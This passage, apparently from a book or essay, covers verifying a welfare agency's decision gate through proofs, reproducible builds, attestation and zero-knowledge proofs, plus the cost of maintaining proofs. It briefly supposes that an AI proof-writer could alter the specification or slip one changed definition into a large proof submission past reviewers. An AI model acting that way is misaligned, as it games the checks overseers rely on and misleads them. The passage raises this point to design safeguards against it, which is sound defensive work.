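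*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) predicts that people will spend less time reviewing code and more time reviewing specifications, giving a 25-line specification as an example. That is a good trade, but reviewers also have to read the definitions behind those lines. For example, the theorem about "echo hello world" depends on a model of a whole computer. For the welfare rule, someone other than the developer should control the file containing the formula and its definitions, and the AI that writes the proof shouldn't be able to change that file.

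### Checking which program the agency runs

A claimant's lawyer could download the gate's source code, formula and proof, run the checker herself, and still not know whether the agency uses that gate. Reproducible builds, hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can each give her some of the missing evidence.

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. The lawyer can then compile the gate and compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the agency publishes. But the fingerprints would also match if everyone used the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in 1984 how a compiler could secretly insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles. A proof about the compiled file, like the one for xv6, avoids this problem because the lawyer only needs the fingerprint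 of the file in the theorem, though she still doesn't know whether the agency runs that file.

Hardware attestation addresses this. A suitable processor takes the fingerprint of a program as it loads and signs that fingerprint with a secret key in the chip. The lawyer's computer first sends a random number that the signature has to include, so the agency can't reuse an old signature. The lawyer has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. In 2025, researchers extracted such a key from an Intel server processor in an attack called WireTap, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server, which the agency has. Attestation is therefore more convincing if an independent body houses the machines.

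A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. This would help an auditor who wants to check two million reductions but has no right to read the claimants' files. The agency first publishes a commitment k to each file, a kind of fingerprint that prevents the agency from changing the file later but reveals nothing about it. For a reduction a, it then proves

$$\exists w:\;\; \mathrm{commit}(w) = k \;\wedge\; G(w, a) = \text{allow}$$

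Here w is the file (with some random data that hides its contents) and G is the gate. The auditor learns only that the gate's rules allow this reduction for the committed file. She has to assume that the cryptography is secure and that the engineers correctly translated G into the equations the method uses. In some versions, she also has to assume that whoever set up the system destroyed a secret number afterward. Producing the proof can take many thousands of times as much computation as running the program. This overhead is manageable for a gate that compares a few dates but a serious obstacle for a large language model.

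Zero-knowledge proofs can also help when a vendor refuses to publish its code. They let the vendor show that it has a valid formal proof about a program with a given fingerprint, without revealing the program or the proof. Cryptographers have built a system that does this for theorems in Lean.

| Method | What the outsider learns | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | This source code produces this file | A compromised compiler |
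| Hardware attestation | This file was loaded on a genuine processor | A stolen key, or a change to the program after loading |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The gate's rules allow this reduction for this file | False information in the file, or an error in the equations |

An agency could pass all these checks and still lower payments by another route. To prevent this, the bank that pays the claimants could refuse any reduction without a valid zero-knowledge proof or attestation. As long as the bank was independent of the agency, the agency could not then lower a payment by running different software. But the proof would still be valid if an official had entered a false date of notice before the agency committed to the record. The claimant is most likely to notice the error, so she should get a copy of that record.

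### Proof maintenance

The proof about the gate still holds when the language model changes, but a proof about a neural network no longer applies after even a little extra training.

If the gate itself changes, the agency needs a new proof. Klein and colleagues report how much work various changes to seL4 caused.

| Change | Design and programming | New proof |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
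| A new function that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Permissions that disappear after one use | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last change was small, but it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. The welfare gate could have the same problem. Its proof assumes that the system never erases a record of notice or a decision. If a privacy law required the agency to delete records after five years, a programmer might need only ten lines of code, but the engineer would have to revise every part of the proof that relied on the records being kept.

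seL4's developers automatically recheck all the proofs after each change to the code. Even so, one of the developers of seL4 called updating the proof significant work and said that some experimental features had waited a long time for verification. In 2014 the versions for certain ARM processors had a proof and the version for Intel's x86 processors did not, although both were called seL4. A claim that software is verified should therefore name the exact version.

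AI should make these updates much less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved their entire proof from Rocq to Lean, which suggests that redoing even a very large proof is now practical. An urgent security fix could still be ready before its proof. The agency would have to choose between a verified gate with a known weakness that the proof doesn't cover and a repaired gate without a proof. Since claimants lose nothing when reductions are delayed, the agency can install the repair and hold all reductions until the checker accepts the new proof.

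Each new version also has a new fingerprint, which the agency has to publish, and the bank has to stop accepting the old one. Otherwise, someone could reinstall an old version that has a valid proof and a known security hole. The greatest risk in an update may be a small change to the specification. An AI might submit 40,000 lines of new proof with one altered definition, and a tired reviewer could easily miss the alteration. Ordinary software can compare the formula and its definitions with the approved copy and block the release if anything differs. The agency should also repeat the interface tests, because an update to the scanning software can cause it to misfile a claimant's reply without affecting the proof.
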